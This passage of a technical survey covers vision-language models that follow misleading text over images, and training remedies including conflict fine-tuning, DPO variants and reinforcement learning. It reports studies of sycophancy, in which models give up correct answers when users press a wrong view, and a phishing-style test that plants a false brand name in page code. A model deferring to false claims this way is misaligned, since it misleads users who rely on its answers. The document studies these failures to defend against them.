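Some of the protection is available without training. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) compared a model's answers with and without a retrieved document in the prompt. This check improved accuracy when documents were misleading, but it also made the model answer fewer questions. Falling back on the image-only answer failed when the image was badly degraded.

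### Mathematics problems and web pages

Deng and colleagues also tested the trained models on tasks outside VQAv2. MathVista contains mathematics questions about charts, diagrams and other pictures. In the brand test, the models identify which company a web page belongs to, given a screenshot and the text of the page's code. The models were also tested on scanned documents, where both again gained most with false text. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

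| Test | Model | No added text | True text | False text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.8 → 35.3 | 74.8 → 68.7 | 19.7 → 23.5 | 28.4 → 32.7 |
| MathVista | Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.4 → 58.5 | 77.8 → 74.0 | 28.9 → 40.3 | 54.9 → 57.2 |
| Brands | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78.6 → 81.4 | 77.6 → 78.3 | 62.5 → 69.5 | 16.3 → 69.1 |
| Brands | Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.7 → 89.4 | 88.9 → 90.1 | 86.5 → 88.8 | 70.2 → 87.4 |

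The training transferred poorly to mathematics. LLaVA gained 3.8 points with false text and lost 6.1 with true text, so by the same calculation the training improves overall results only if more than about 62% of the texts are false. For Qwen the figure is 25%. Relying less on the text does little for a model that can't solve the problem from the picture, which may explain why the weaker model gained less.

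The false text in the brand test imitates an attack by a phishing site. Deng and colleagues inserted an invented brand, such as "MobrisPremier", into the page's code and left the screenshot unchanged. Screenshots often include rendered text, such as the real company's name, so the conflict is partly between text in the code and text in the image.

On brands, training raised LLaVA's accuracy from 16% to 69% when the text was irrelevant (a Wikipedia passage in place of the page's code). That accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the rise in its average over the three kinds of text. The gains with false brand names were much smaller. Deng and colleagues report LLaVA's accuracy with false brands before training as 62.5% in one place and 55.3% in another, so its gain was either 7 or 14 points.

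The instruction to focus on the image also looks worse here than it did on photographs. Deng and colleagues' summary lists LLaVA's average accuracy on brands as 46.4% without the instruction and 47.4% with it. But the three accuracies behind the 46.4% figure average 52.1%, so the instruction apparently lowered accuracy. With the 55.3% figure, the average would be 49.7%, still above the 47.4% with the instruction. Qwen's average rose from 81.9% to 84.5% with the instruction and reached 88.8% with fine-tuning.

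### What the text-only examples and extra data added

A fifth of the training examples had no image. To test their effect, Deng and colleagues retrained LLaVA without them, keeping the total number of examples the same. The retrained model tended to reject typed text whether it was true or false. The model trained with the image-free examples distinguished true text from false better, and its text preference ratio was up to 40 points higher for true text.

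This makes sense because a model that ignores the text when it is the only evidence has to guess, and the loss is high. The closed jars in the label examples have a similar effect. Examples with true text and a clear photograph can't fully replace these cases, because a model can often answer from the photograph alone.

Deng and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. As the number grew, LLaVA's text preference ratio with false text fell from 58% to 25%, while the ratio with true text stayed fairly steady. More data therefore made the model more selective about which text it followed. Both ablations used only LLaVA and prompt text, so they don't show how many examples a developer would need for labels.

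*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) allows a rough comparison with training that concentrates on data in which the image is informative. This method raised accuracy from 30.5% to 39.3% on a test with false captions modelled on Deng and colleagues'. The much larger gains from conflict examples suggest that practice with false text helps on this kind of test, although differences between the models may explain some of the gap.

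### The training-imbalance theorem

Deng and colleagues suggest that text dominance arises because models train on far more text than images. Their theorem considers a model trained on N text-only examples and M examples with images, all mixed together. Ignoring constant factors and logarithms, it gives these upper limits on the expected loss for new examples:

text-only loss ≤ E(text) + M/(N + M) × D + G

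image-and-text loss ≤ E(image) + N/(N + M) × D + G

E is the lowest expected loss the model could reach on that kind of data with any allowed setting of its weights. D is the largest difference between the two expected losses that any allowed setting could produce. G shrinks as the total amount of data grows.

The middle terms arise because training minimises the average loss over the whole mixture, in which the image examples have a weight of M/(N + M). For any model parameters, the mixture's expected loss differs from the image loss by N/(N + M) times the difference between the text and image losses, which is at most D. If 99 examples in 100 are text-only, the middle term is 0.99 × D for image data and 0.01 × D for text, so the model may end up worse at using images.

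The theorem doesn't prove that the imbalance causes text dominance. A higher upper limit on the loss doesn't mean the actual loss is higher, and a model that does badly on images might give some other wrong answer instead of following false text. The theorem also doesn't model conflicts between an image and a text. Its argument applies to any two kinds of data, such as photographs and drawings, so it shows nothing specific to text.

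The theorem also assumes that training mixes all the data from the start. Most assistants learn from text first and images later, and the order can affect what they retain. For example, Deng and colleagues' fix added 800 examples with images to a vast training history. This barely changed N/(N + M), yet LLaVA's text preference ratio with false text fell from 86% to 20%.

Not all models built on text-trained language models favour text. Basavaraj and Chandel measured how strongly the image alone and the document alone favoured each answer, then estimated how much weight four models gave to each when given both. Two LLaVA models gave text 1.23 and 1.32 times the weight of the image. The ratio was 0.94 for Qwen2-VL and 0.68 for InternVL3, so InternVL3 clearly favoured the image. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) also reports that models often favoured images when the evidence contradicted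 what they had learned in training.

The preference can reverse within one model. When Dassen and colleagues gave no instruction about which source to use, Qwen3.5-4B followed the caption in 84% of conflicts on one benchmark and the image in 70% on another. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) found that the same model leaned towards the image on clean scanned documents and towards the text on real-world photographs. Slightly blurring the documents turned it towards the text. The ratio of text to images in the model's training was the same throughout, so that ratio alone can't explain these reversals.

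Several other causes are possible. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) partly blames the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions about images, and proposes an extra loss term to counter it. *MaLoRA* (2025) points to the language model's attention, where the numbers used to match image patches to the current query fall outside the range familiar from text. This can distort how much weight the patches get. Wu and colleagues add that text carries more information per token, so a model can often find a shortcut in the text. These explanations are compatible with a training imbalance, and more than one may be right.

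### Misleading users and stubborn models

False text can also come from a user who disagrees with the model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) suggests that this is partly a separate problem. Text-only models deferred to claims in the prompt before any training as assistants. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent at that stage, but appeared in every model trained as an assistant. A model that learns to question a typed description may therefore still give up a stated answer when a user objects.

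*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025) studied both situations with typed opinions about images. In some of its yes-or-no tests, the user added a hesitant opinion to the question, such as "I think the answer is yes, but I'm really not sure". In others, the user objected after the model answered and asked it to try again.

The first attempt was plain supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the user was misleading and the target answer was always the true one. The trained models rarely gave up a right answer, but they also rejected most valid corrections. In such data, ignoring the user always lowers the loss, so training doesn't teach the model to recognize when the user is right.

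The table shows how often the models gave up a right answer when the user pressed for a wrong one, and how often they changed a wrong answer when the user was correct. The third method is Pi and colleagues' remedy, Sycophantic Reflective Tuning.

| Model | Training | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 13.00% | 34.39% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 0.55% | 6.18% |
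| Qwen2-VL-7B | Reflective tuning | 3.47% | 28.86% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 19.34% | 41.73% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 0.55% | 2.17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Reflective tuning | 6.61% | 25.20% |

With more data of the same kind, the plainly fine-tuned Qwen model still rejected most corrections. It accepted 2.6% after training on 8,000 examples and 6.2% after training on 30,000. Plain fine-tuning also made the models somewhat worse when the user offered no opinion. Qwen's score fell from 1,847 to 1,754 out of 2,200, but only to 1,827 with reflective tuning.

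Adding valid corrections to the training data helps, but an earlier experiment suggests that it isn't enough. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, trained LLaVA-1.5 to reject false objections and accept true ones, with equal weight on the two losses:

L = −log p(right answer | false objection) − log p(right answer | true objection)

The training set combined 1,000 such examples with about 664,000 ordinary ones. After training, the model gave up 25.4% of its right answers, down from 94.6%, but it also accepted only 42.1% of corrections, down from 98.6%. The untrained model agreed with nearly everything, so its high acceptance rate is little evidence of judgement. The trained model distinguished better between good and bad objections, with the gap between the two rates widening from 4 to 17 points, but it still rejected most of the good ones.

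### Training the model to examine the user's claim

Pi and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to write out a check before it answers. The model describes the relevant parts of the image and considers whether the user's claim fits them. In one example, the user types a false suggestion that Lorene Scafaria didn't direct the film on a poster. The model finds her directing credit in the poster's text and rejects the suggestion.

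The description step is based on a comparison in which Pi and colleagues replaced images with written descriptions of the same facts. Models changed their answers less often with descriptions. GPT-4o, for example, changed 7.5% of its answers with descriptions and 12.4% with images. Like Deng and colleagues, Pi and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, arguing that models are less confident about images because they were trained on less image data. As evidence, they report that lowering an image's resolution usually made models change their answers more often. This fits the idea that uncertain models defer to users, but it doesn't show that the balance of training data made them uncertain.

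Pi and colleagues built the training set from about 30,000 questions in existing collections, including some on charts, documents and book covers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the misleading and corrective opinions and the three-part answers. In the two-round examples, the loss excluded the model's first answer, which could be wrong, so that the model wouldn't learn to repeat it.

Reflective tuning kept most of Qwen's tendency to accept corrections, but only about 60% of LLaVA's. The best choice of model depends on how often users are right. Because the questions have only two answers, exactly one side is right whenever the user and the model disagree. Pi and colleagues don't calculate a break-even point, but their rates for Qwen imply that plain fine-tuning gives the most right answers if users are right in fewer than about 11% of disagreements. Reflective tuning is best between 11% and 63%, and above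 that the original model is best because it changes its answer most readily. For LLaVA, reflective tuning is best between 21% and 44%. These figures are approximate because the rates combine several ways of expressing an opinion.

The written reasoning about the user's claim contributes much of the method's effect. When Pi and colleagues removed that step but kept the description, Qwen accepted only 10.2% of corrections, compared with 28.9% for the full method. It also gave up fewer right answers, 1.6% instead of 3.5%, so it behaved more like the stubborn model.

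Prompting an untrained Qwen model to follow the same steps did not work as well as training. The prompted model accepted 60.0% of corrections but gave up 35.1% of its right answers, compared with 13.0% without the prompt. Reasoning at length apparently increased the influence of the user's opinion unless the model had been trained to assess that opinion.

Answering with written reasoning also took about 3.6 times as long. On one graphics processor, 1,200 questions took 7 minutes 39 seconds with it and 2 minutes 9 seconds without it.

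## Preference training that rewards answers based on the image

Preference training looks well suited to text dominance, because the developer can mark the answer that the misleading text supports as the worse one in each pair. For the apple labelled "pear", "apple" is the better answer and "pear" the worse. Whether training makes the model use the image of the fruit depends on how the developer builds the pairs.

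### How direct preference optimization works

DPO starts from a common goal in training language models, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the original model. Let x be the whole input (the image and the question), y an answer and r(x, y) its reward. The trained model gives the answer a probability of π(y | x), and the frozen copy of the original gives it π_ref(y | x). Training maximises the average reward minus β times the distance between the two models' probabilities, measured by the KL divergence. The best possible model under this goal is

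π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normalizing term, a sum over every possible answer that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because a model can write far too many answers. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = R(y | x) + β log Z(x), where R(y | x) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The next step assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer y_w to answer y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Both answers have the same input, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. That leaves a loss that the developer can compute:

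L = −log σ(R(y_w | x) − R(y_l | x))

Unlike reinforcement learning, this needs no separate reward function, and the model doesn't have to generate answers during training.

Suppose the original model gives "apple" a probability of 0.2 and "pear" 0.6, and β is 0.1. Before training, R is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.693. If training changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.3, the loss falls to 0.616. But if they become 0.1 and 0.02, the loss falls further, to 0.567, even though the model is now half as likely to answer "apple" as it was before. The other 88% of the probability is now on answers outside the pair.

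### Lowering the loss without looking at the image

An ordinary DPO pair has one image and two answers, so the model can use any difference between the answers to lower the loss. If "apple" is the better answer more often than "pear", the model can lower the loss by favouring "apple" for every question about fruit. Swapping names within pairs removes this shortcut, but another remains if every label in the images is false. The worse answer is then always the word on the label, so the model can lower the loss by giving a lower probability to whatever word it reads there, without identifying the fruit.

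Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested how much DPO depends on images. They trained one copy of Bunny, a model with about three billion weights, on 10,000 preference pairs, and another on the same pairs without the images. The two copies scored about the same on MMHalBench, a test of invented details in answers about pictures, and the one trained without images was if anything slightly better. However, ordinary DPO had only raised the score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement that the images could have caused. The experiment shows that a model can get this small gain from the answers' wording alone, but not that DPO always ignores images.

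### Pairing an intact image with a damaged one

The remedy in *MDPO* was to add a second kind of pair, with one answer and two images. The better image m is the original, and the worse image m′ is a random crop of less than 20% of it. The loss compares R for the right answer across the two images:

L_image = −log σ(R(y_w | m, q) − R(y_w | m′, q))

Here q is the question. A habit of answering "apple" to everything raises both terms equally, so it no longer helps.

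The method, called mDPO, also adds an anchor, which discourages the model from making the right answer less likely than it was originally:

L_anchor = −log σ(R(y_w | m, q))

In the example above, the anchor loss is 0.648 when "apple" rises to 0.5 and 0.728 when it falls to 0.1. Adding the ordinary DPO loss gives totals of 1.264 and 1.295, so the outcome with the higher probability of "apple" now has the lower loss. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the ordinary, image and anchor losses.

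The table shows what each part contributed for Bunny. The last column is the percentage of responses on a separate test, Object HalBench, that mentioned an object not in the picture.

| Training | MMHalBench score (out of 6) | Responses with invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| DPO and image pairs | 2.50 | 34.3% |
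| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0% |

The image pairs helped more than the anchor, and combining them produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. Some of the improvement came from saying less, since on a third test Bunny's descriptions covered 67.4% of the objects in the pictures after mDPO, down from 75.6%.

Wang and colleagues also report results on MMHalBench questions whose text contains a false premise about the picture. Bunny scored 0.83 on these before training, 1.50 after ordinary DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. The gain from mDPO is large, but it is based on only about a dozen questions, since the benchmark has 96 questions in eight categories.

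The rate of invented objects was 40.7% when the worse image was an unrelated picture, compared with 27.0% for the small crops, because an unrelated picture is too easy to reject. But random crops could do harm for labelled objects. A crop that happens to keep the apple and lose the label supports the answer "apple" better than the original does, yet the loss would lower that answer's probability. A developer working on labels would do better to cover the fruit and leave the label in view.

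Later comparisons give conflicting results for mDPO. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, retrained three models on about 5,000 preference pairs. Averaged over several tests, mDPO did worse than ordinary DPO for all three models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it improved the average by 0.2% over the original model, compared with 21.1% for ordinary DPO. These averages combine percentage changes in very different measures, so their exact size means little. The worse images also seem to have come from a diffusion process, not from the small crops that had worked best for Bunny.

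Their explanation is that a model learns too narrow a distinction from a single worse image. If the only alternative to a red apple is a green one, the model may learn to reject green things and still accept a pear. For each answer, they therefore chose three worse images that differed from the original in different ways. This gave the best average for every model, including 30.1% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Three random images gave 22.2% on that model but did worse than ordinary DPO on the other two, so adding more images was not enough.

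### The normalizing terms no longer cancel

The derivation of DPO relies on both answers having the same input. In an image pair the inputs differ, and so do their normalizing terms. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, point out that the difference in reward is really

r(m, q, y) − r(m′, q, y) = R(y | m, q) − R(y | m′, q) + β log [Z(m, q) / Z(m′, q)]

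The image loss in mDPO leaves out the last term. For example, suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. The original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 for the first picture, the apple labelled "pear", and 0.95 for the second, a real pear labelled "pear". The missing term is then about −0.16. The true difference in reward for "apple" is 1, but the ideal model's two R values differ by 1.16. The error varies from pair to pair because it depends on the probability the original model gives the right answer for each picture.

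Putting both images in the same prompt fixes this. The model sees them in a random order, with an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The loss compares two answers to that one input, so the normalizing term is the same for both and cancels again. For labels, the developer could show the apple labelled "pear" next to an edited copy in which the fruit is a pear and the label is unchanged. "Apple" is the better answer when the instruction points to the original image, and "pear" is better when it points to the edited copy.

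People usually ask about one picture at a time, so Deng, Zou and colleagues also trained on single images. They added a loss that pulls the single-image preferences towards the two-image ones when the two-image preferences are right and more confident. Their training data included 19,453 edited pictures, each with one detail changed. The table gives average scores on five tests of hallucination and visual perception after training on these edited pictures.

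| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 60.40 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 62.02 | 66.24 |
| Best earlier method | 62.11 | 66.34 |
| Both images in one prompt | 63.35 | 66.82 |

The new method came first for both models, by 1.24 and 0.48 points, but it is unclear how much of that lead comes from fixing the mathematics. In a direct test, training on image pairs alone scored lower than training on answer pairs alone, by 1.97 points with generated pictures and 0.56 points with edited ones. However, this test changed both what the model learned to compare and whether the normalizing terms cancelled. Adding the supposedly flawed image pairs and an anchor to ordinary DPO, as mDPO does, still raised the average for both models. Removing the anchors from the new method lowered the first model's score by 2.20 points, which is more than the method's lead over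 its rivals.

The objection also shows only that the image loss doesn't follow from the DPO derivation, and a loss can be useful without following from it. A developer can compare R between pictures and train the model to make it higher for the right one. In practice, differences in difficulty between pictures could distort this training, but the measured harm so far is small.

### Rewarding the model for using a caption

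DPO may also fail to teach a model to use text that it receives alongside the image. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, studied this with true typed captions. They measured how strongly a model preferred the better answer to the worse one with the caption in the prompt, and again without it:

gain = [R(y_w | image, question, caption) − R(y_l | image, question, caption)] − [R(y_w | image, question) − R(y_l | image, question)]

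The gains clustered near zero after ordinary DPO and two of its variants. Ko, Park and colleagues call this context blindness, which is a little misleading. R compares the trained model with the original, so a gain of zero means that training hasn't changed the caption's effect. If a caption multiplied the right answer's odds by ten both before and after training, the gain would be zero even though the model clearly uses the caption. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the evidence that models often follow false captions.

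C²-DPO adds a loss that rewards a larger gain from including the caption. Because the model could increase this gain by getting worse when the caption is missing, the method also applies ordinary DPO to the prompt without the caption. On Object HalBench, 1.6% of Qwen2-VL-2B's responses contained invented objects after C²-DPO, compared with 2.5% after DPO on the same captioned data. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shares were 4.8% and 5.9%. Without DPO on the caption-free prompt, the loss that rewards the gain gave no improvement on this measure for LLaVA and made Qwen worse.

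Ko and colleagues also tested the models on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. LLaVA scored 58.2% before and after training, while Qwen went from 78.2% to 78.4%. This is modest evidence that preference training can leave reading ability intact, at least when none of the training pairs penalises reading.

The method can't be applied unchanged to false text. With true captions, it rewards the model for relying more on the text. If the caption instead named a pear, the same loss would reward the model for being surer of "apple" than it is with no caption, which is unreasonable because the caption is evidence against "apple". Removing the image instead of the caption would be more promising, because the loss would then reward preferences that grow stronger when the model can see the apple.

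### Pairing real images that have opposite answers

In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired real pathology slides, which are very large scans of tissue, to avoid the traces that damage or editing can leave in an image. In one example, the question is whether a breast cancer shows necrosis (dead tissue), and the two slides come from patients whose pathology reports give opposite answers. Both slides show the same type of cancer, in tissue supplied by the same institution, so differences in staining or scanning are less likely to reveal the answer.

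If A and B are the two images and y_A and y_B their right answers, the loss in this method, Pair-DPO, is

L = −½ log σ(R(y_A | A) − R(y_A | B)) − ½ log σ(R(y_B | B) − R(y_B | A))

Each half keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. Anything the two images share, including the question and how often each answer is right, adds equally to both R values and cancels. The normalizing terms still differ between the images, but the missing term has opposite signs in the two halves, so the errors partly offset each other.

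For labelled objects, A and B could be an apple and a pear, both labelled "pear", so that they differ only in the fruit.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared three ways to train the same model for another 2,000 steps: on ordinary examples only, with mDPO pairs added, and with their real pairs added. Their version of mDPO damaged a slide by removing the parts related to the disease.

| Measure | Ordinary examples only | With mDPO pairs | With real pairs |
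|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-weighted accuracy | 12.55 | 13.94 | 15.29 |
| Answer changes in the right direction | 60.5% | 60.7% | 65.5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.084 | 0.090 | 0.108 |

Evidence-weighted accuracy is the model's accuracy multiplied by the proportion of its no-image errors that the image removes. The second row covers cases where the model answered the two slides differently, for which guessing would score 50%. Sensitivity adds up the sizes of the changes in all the answers' probabilities when one slide replaces the other. A value of 0.108 means only about five percentage points of probability moved between answers.

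Only the differences in sensitivity are clearly larger than the measurement uncertainty. The 95% intervals for the other two measures overlap considerably. The results are therefore good evidence that real pairs made the model respond more to a change of slide, but weaker evidence that its responses became more accurate. The difference in sensitivity between real and damaged pairs was larger when the researchers trained on pairs alone. Sensitivity was 0.072 before the extra training, and it rose to 0.190 with real pairs and fell to 0.067 with damaged ones.

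The same loss worked on everyday photographs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained eight general models on pairs from NaturalBench, which pairs two images with a question that has a different answer for each. Sensitivity was 6% to 25% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of steps, but accuracy on individual questions was only 0.17 to 1.65 percentage points higher. Ordinary fine-tuning on well-matched examples had already produced most of the benefit.

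### Changing one detail of a chart

Charts make it easier to control what differs within a pair, because a program draws them. In *Learning More from Less*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a chart's code, a question and the answer, and asked it to change only what the answer depended on. For the question "Which bar is higher?", it might shorten bar A so that the answer becomes B. Other edits changed a number, a title or a label, so training on many of the pairs rewarded careful reading of the text in the chart.

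Each chart pair supplied both kinds of preference. In one, the model saw the original chart and had to prefer that chart's answer to the altered chart's answer. In the other, the answer stayed fixed and the model had to assign it a higher probability given the original chart than given the altered one. The table compares training methods for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on CharXiv, a test based on charts from scientific papers.

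| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.36% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 examples | 67.40% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the 4,000 original charts | 65.88% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the originals and their 4,000 altered versions | 65.08% |
| Answer pairs only | 66.74% |
| Image pairs only | 67.36% |
| Both kinds of pair | 68.94% |

Preference training on both kinds of pair scored 3.86 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on the same 8,000 charts, which is the fairest comparison. Training on the altered charts as separate examples didn't help at all, so the benefit came from comparing them directly. The choice of loss mattered less. On the same pairs, mDPO scored 68.10% and a method with symmetrical image pairs scored 69.34%.

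Accuracy rose much more when the two charts in a training pair looked less alike. Bao and colleagues had a model rate the similarity of the charts in 10,000 pairs. Training on the less similar half raised accuracy to 69.26%, while the more similar half raised it to only 61.80%, barely above the untrained model. This may be partly because they trained only the language model and kept the vision encoder and connector fixed. If the encoder turns two charts into nearly the same numbers, the language model has little to learn from except noise. Adding irrelevant changes, such as different colours, also reduced the benefit.

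This qualifies the earlier advice to make the worse image similar to the original. A change the model can hardly detect is no better than an unrelated picture, which is too easy to reject. For labelled fruit, an apple and a pear with clearly different shapes would be a safer pair than two fruits that even a person has to study to tell apart.

Most of these tests measure object hallucination or general visual skill, and a model can improve on them without getting better at resisting misleading text. The table lists what each method's tests covered.

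| Method | What differs within a pair | Main tests | Tested with misleading text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | The answers, or an intact and a damaged image | Invented objects and details | About a dozen questions with false typed premises |
| Three worse images | The answers, or one image and three others | Invented objects, general vision | No |
| Both images in one prompt | The answers | Invented objects, general vision | No |
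| C²-DPO | The answers, with and without a caption | Invented objects, reading in photographs | No, the captions were true |
| Pair-DPO | Two real images with opposite answers | Pathology, everyday photographs | No |
| Chart pairs | The answers, or two versions of a chart | Chart questions | No |
| DPO on false passages | The answers | False passages, typed and rendered | Yes |

### When the false evidence is a page of text

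The last row refers to *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, in which the image is a page of rendered text with no objects. Suppose a model has learned who wrote a novel. The prompt includes a typed passage that names someone else as the author, and an image of another passage that names a third person. The model can answer with the author named in the typed passage, the one named in the image, or the one it had already learned.

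The researchers kept only questions that the model answered the same way five times out of five without any passage. They then asked each question three times with the passages, and counted the model as following a source only if all three answers agreed with it. From these rates they calculated an image-over-text gap:

gap = 100 × (image-following rate − text-following rate) / (image-following rate + text-following rate)

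A gap of 100 means that the model always chose the rendered page over the typed passage, −100 means that it always chose the typed passage, and zero means an even split. The gap is the text preference ratio on a different scale, comparing typed text with rendered text. For example, a gap of −68.97 means that the model chose the typed passage in about 84% of the cases where it followed either one.

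The order of the passages had a large effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a gap of −68.97 when the image came first and 73.82 when the typed passage came first, so it usually followed whichever came last. Eight of the 13 models in the study switched passages in this way on the same question set, ConflictQA. The two LLaVA models followed the typed passage in either order. Misreading can't explain these results, because Qwen could copy the rendered passages almost perfectly.

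The researchers tried four ways to reduce the imbalance in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the gap before and after each. The starting values vary partly because the researchers tested steering on a subset of the questions.

| Method | Image first | Typed passage first |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to consider both sources | −68.97 → −17.54 | 73.82 → 45.69 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −68.97 → −67.07 | 73.82 → 52.04 |
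| DPO | −68.89 → −88.08 | 68.47 → 65.57 |
| Steering, strongest setting | −38.64 → −86.96 | 77.77 → 60.00 |

Supervised fine-tuning used LoRA and 2,620 examples. In 1,834 of these, a rendered passage supported a false answer and the target was the true one. The other 786 paired an image with a typed claim that contradicted it. The training clearly reduced the preference for the image when the typed passage came first, but it hardly changed the preference for typed text when the image came first.

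DPO used the same 1,834 false passages, with the true answer as the chosen response and the rendered passage's answer as the rejected one. It made little difference when the typed passage came first. When the image came first, it strengthened the existing preference for prompt text, raising the typed passage's share from about 84% to 94%. A simple explanation is that the rejected answer always came from the image, so training discouraged the model from relying on rendered pages but not on the prompt.

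The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and DPO is confounded because the supervised training had 786 more examples and twice the learning rate. The test was also small, with 135 pairs of passages for this model, each used in two arrangements. If we treat the answers as independent, the standard error of each starting gap is roughly 4 to 5 points. Changes of two or three points mean little, but the 22-point drop after supervised fine-tuning and the 19-point shift towards prompt text after DPO are probably real.

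Steering changes the model's internal activity as it writes, without changing its weights. The researchers took the average activity in four layers when the model followed the typed passage, subtracted the average when it followed the image, and added the difference while the model wrote new answers. Like DPO, steering at its strongest setting moved the model towards the typed text in both orders, which helped in one and hurt in the other.

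The paper describes supervised fine-tuning as the most effective remedy, but for Qwen the plain instruction reduced both gaps by more. With the instruction, however, GPT-5.4's gap went from 1.80 to 71.26 when the image came first. An instruction is therefore risky to apply without testing, but it's easy to test.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily better, because the study defines both passages as false and the gap, like the text preference ratio, excludes "neither" answers, which here include the correct one. A model that followed each false passage half the time would have a gap of zero. (The account of the steering experiment instead describes the typed passage as correct, in which case moving towards it would be an improvement.) The rates at which the model followed the image are more informative. When given only a false rendered passage, Qwen followed it 92.89% of the time before supervised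 fine-tuning and 83.26% afterwards. When given only a true rendered passage that contradicted the model's own answer, it followed the passage 80.36% of the time before and 83.93% afterwards. Encouragingly, training reduced how often the model followed false passages but not true ones, though it still followed most of the false ones.

How software prepares the image can matter more than any of this training. Without changing Qwen's weights, the researchers cut its input images into 336-pixel squares, as LLaVA's software does, and its gap went from 9.71 to −37.23 in a test with one passage at a time. A developer who compares a model before and after training needs to keep the image processing the same.

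### A set of pairs for labelled objects

The DPO result suggests that preference pairs should not always penalize reliance on the same source. For labels, a developer could combine the following pairs, which include both the answer pairs of ordinary DPO and the image pairs of the later methods.

| Question | Better | Worse | What the pair rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is this? | "Apple", for an apple labelled "pear" | "Pear", for the same picture | Rejecting a false label |
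| What is this? | "Apple", for an apple labelled "apple" | "Pear", for the same picture | Accepting a true label |
| What is this? | "Apple", for an apple labelled "pear" | "Apple", for a pear labelled "pear" | Looking at the fruit |
| What does the label say? | "Pear", for an apple labelled "pear" | "Apple", for the same picture | Reading the label instead of naming the fruit |
| What does the label say? | "Pear", for an apple labelled "pear" | "Pear", for an apple labelled "plum" | Reading the word itself |

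The two image pairs, in the third and fifth rows, best separate recognising the fruit from reading the label. In the third row, both pictures have the same label, so the model can lower the loss only by using the fruit. In the fifth, both show the same fruit, so the model has to read the label. Each pair also needs a counterpart with the preference reversed, such as one in which "pear" is the right answer for the pear and the wrong one for the apple. Otherwise the model could favour one picture for something incidental, such as its background. None of the studies above trained on a set like this, so its effect on text dominance is unknown.

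## Reinforcement learning and visual-grounding objectives

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself, whereas in preference training the developer supplies the wrong answer in each pair. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct mistakes the developer didn't think of. In *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on five open models, using questions that contradict the picture.

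### Questions about things that aren't there

The MMMC dataset contains 20,000 items, each with a photograph, a question that assumes something false, and a target answer. In one example, the photograph shows a dog surfing, the question is "What color is the ball?", and the target answer points out that there is no ball.

In MMMC, the question conflicts with the image. No image has a label or sign that contradicts an object, so the results aren't direct evidence about that kind of conflict. The questions also differ from the false captions in earlier tests because the user asks about the false detail instead of stating it as fact.

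Zhang and colleagues started with photographs and questions from Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated pictures. GPT-4o-mini replaced an object, an attribute or a relationship in each question with a wrong one. For a photograph of a hummingbird, the new question was "How many fins does the fish have?" GPT-4o-mini also wrote the target answers from a written description of the conflict, so that it couldn't misread the picture. After people checked the items, 18,000 went into the training set and 2,000 into the test set.

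For reinforcement learning, a judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared each answer with the target, and the reward was +1 if the two meant the same and −1 if they didn't. "There is no ball" and "I can't see a ball here" get the same reward, whereas supervised fine-tuning rewards only the target's exact wording. The judge was given the question, the answer and the target but not the picture, so an error in the target would produce wrong rewards.

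### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

The table gives hallucination rates, the percentage of answers to the test questions that treated the false detail as real. A model from the GPT-4o family judged the answers. The "instruction" column is for untrained models prompted to check whether the image contains what the question mentions. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds.

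| Model | Untrained | Instruction | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.60 | 84.70 | 52.28 ± 0.92 | 29.78 ± 2.04 |
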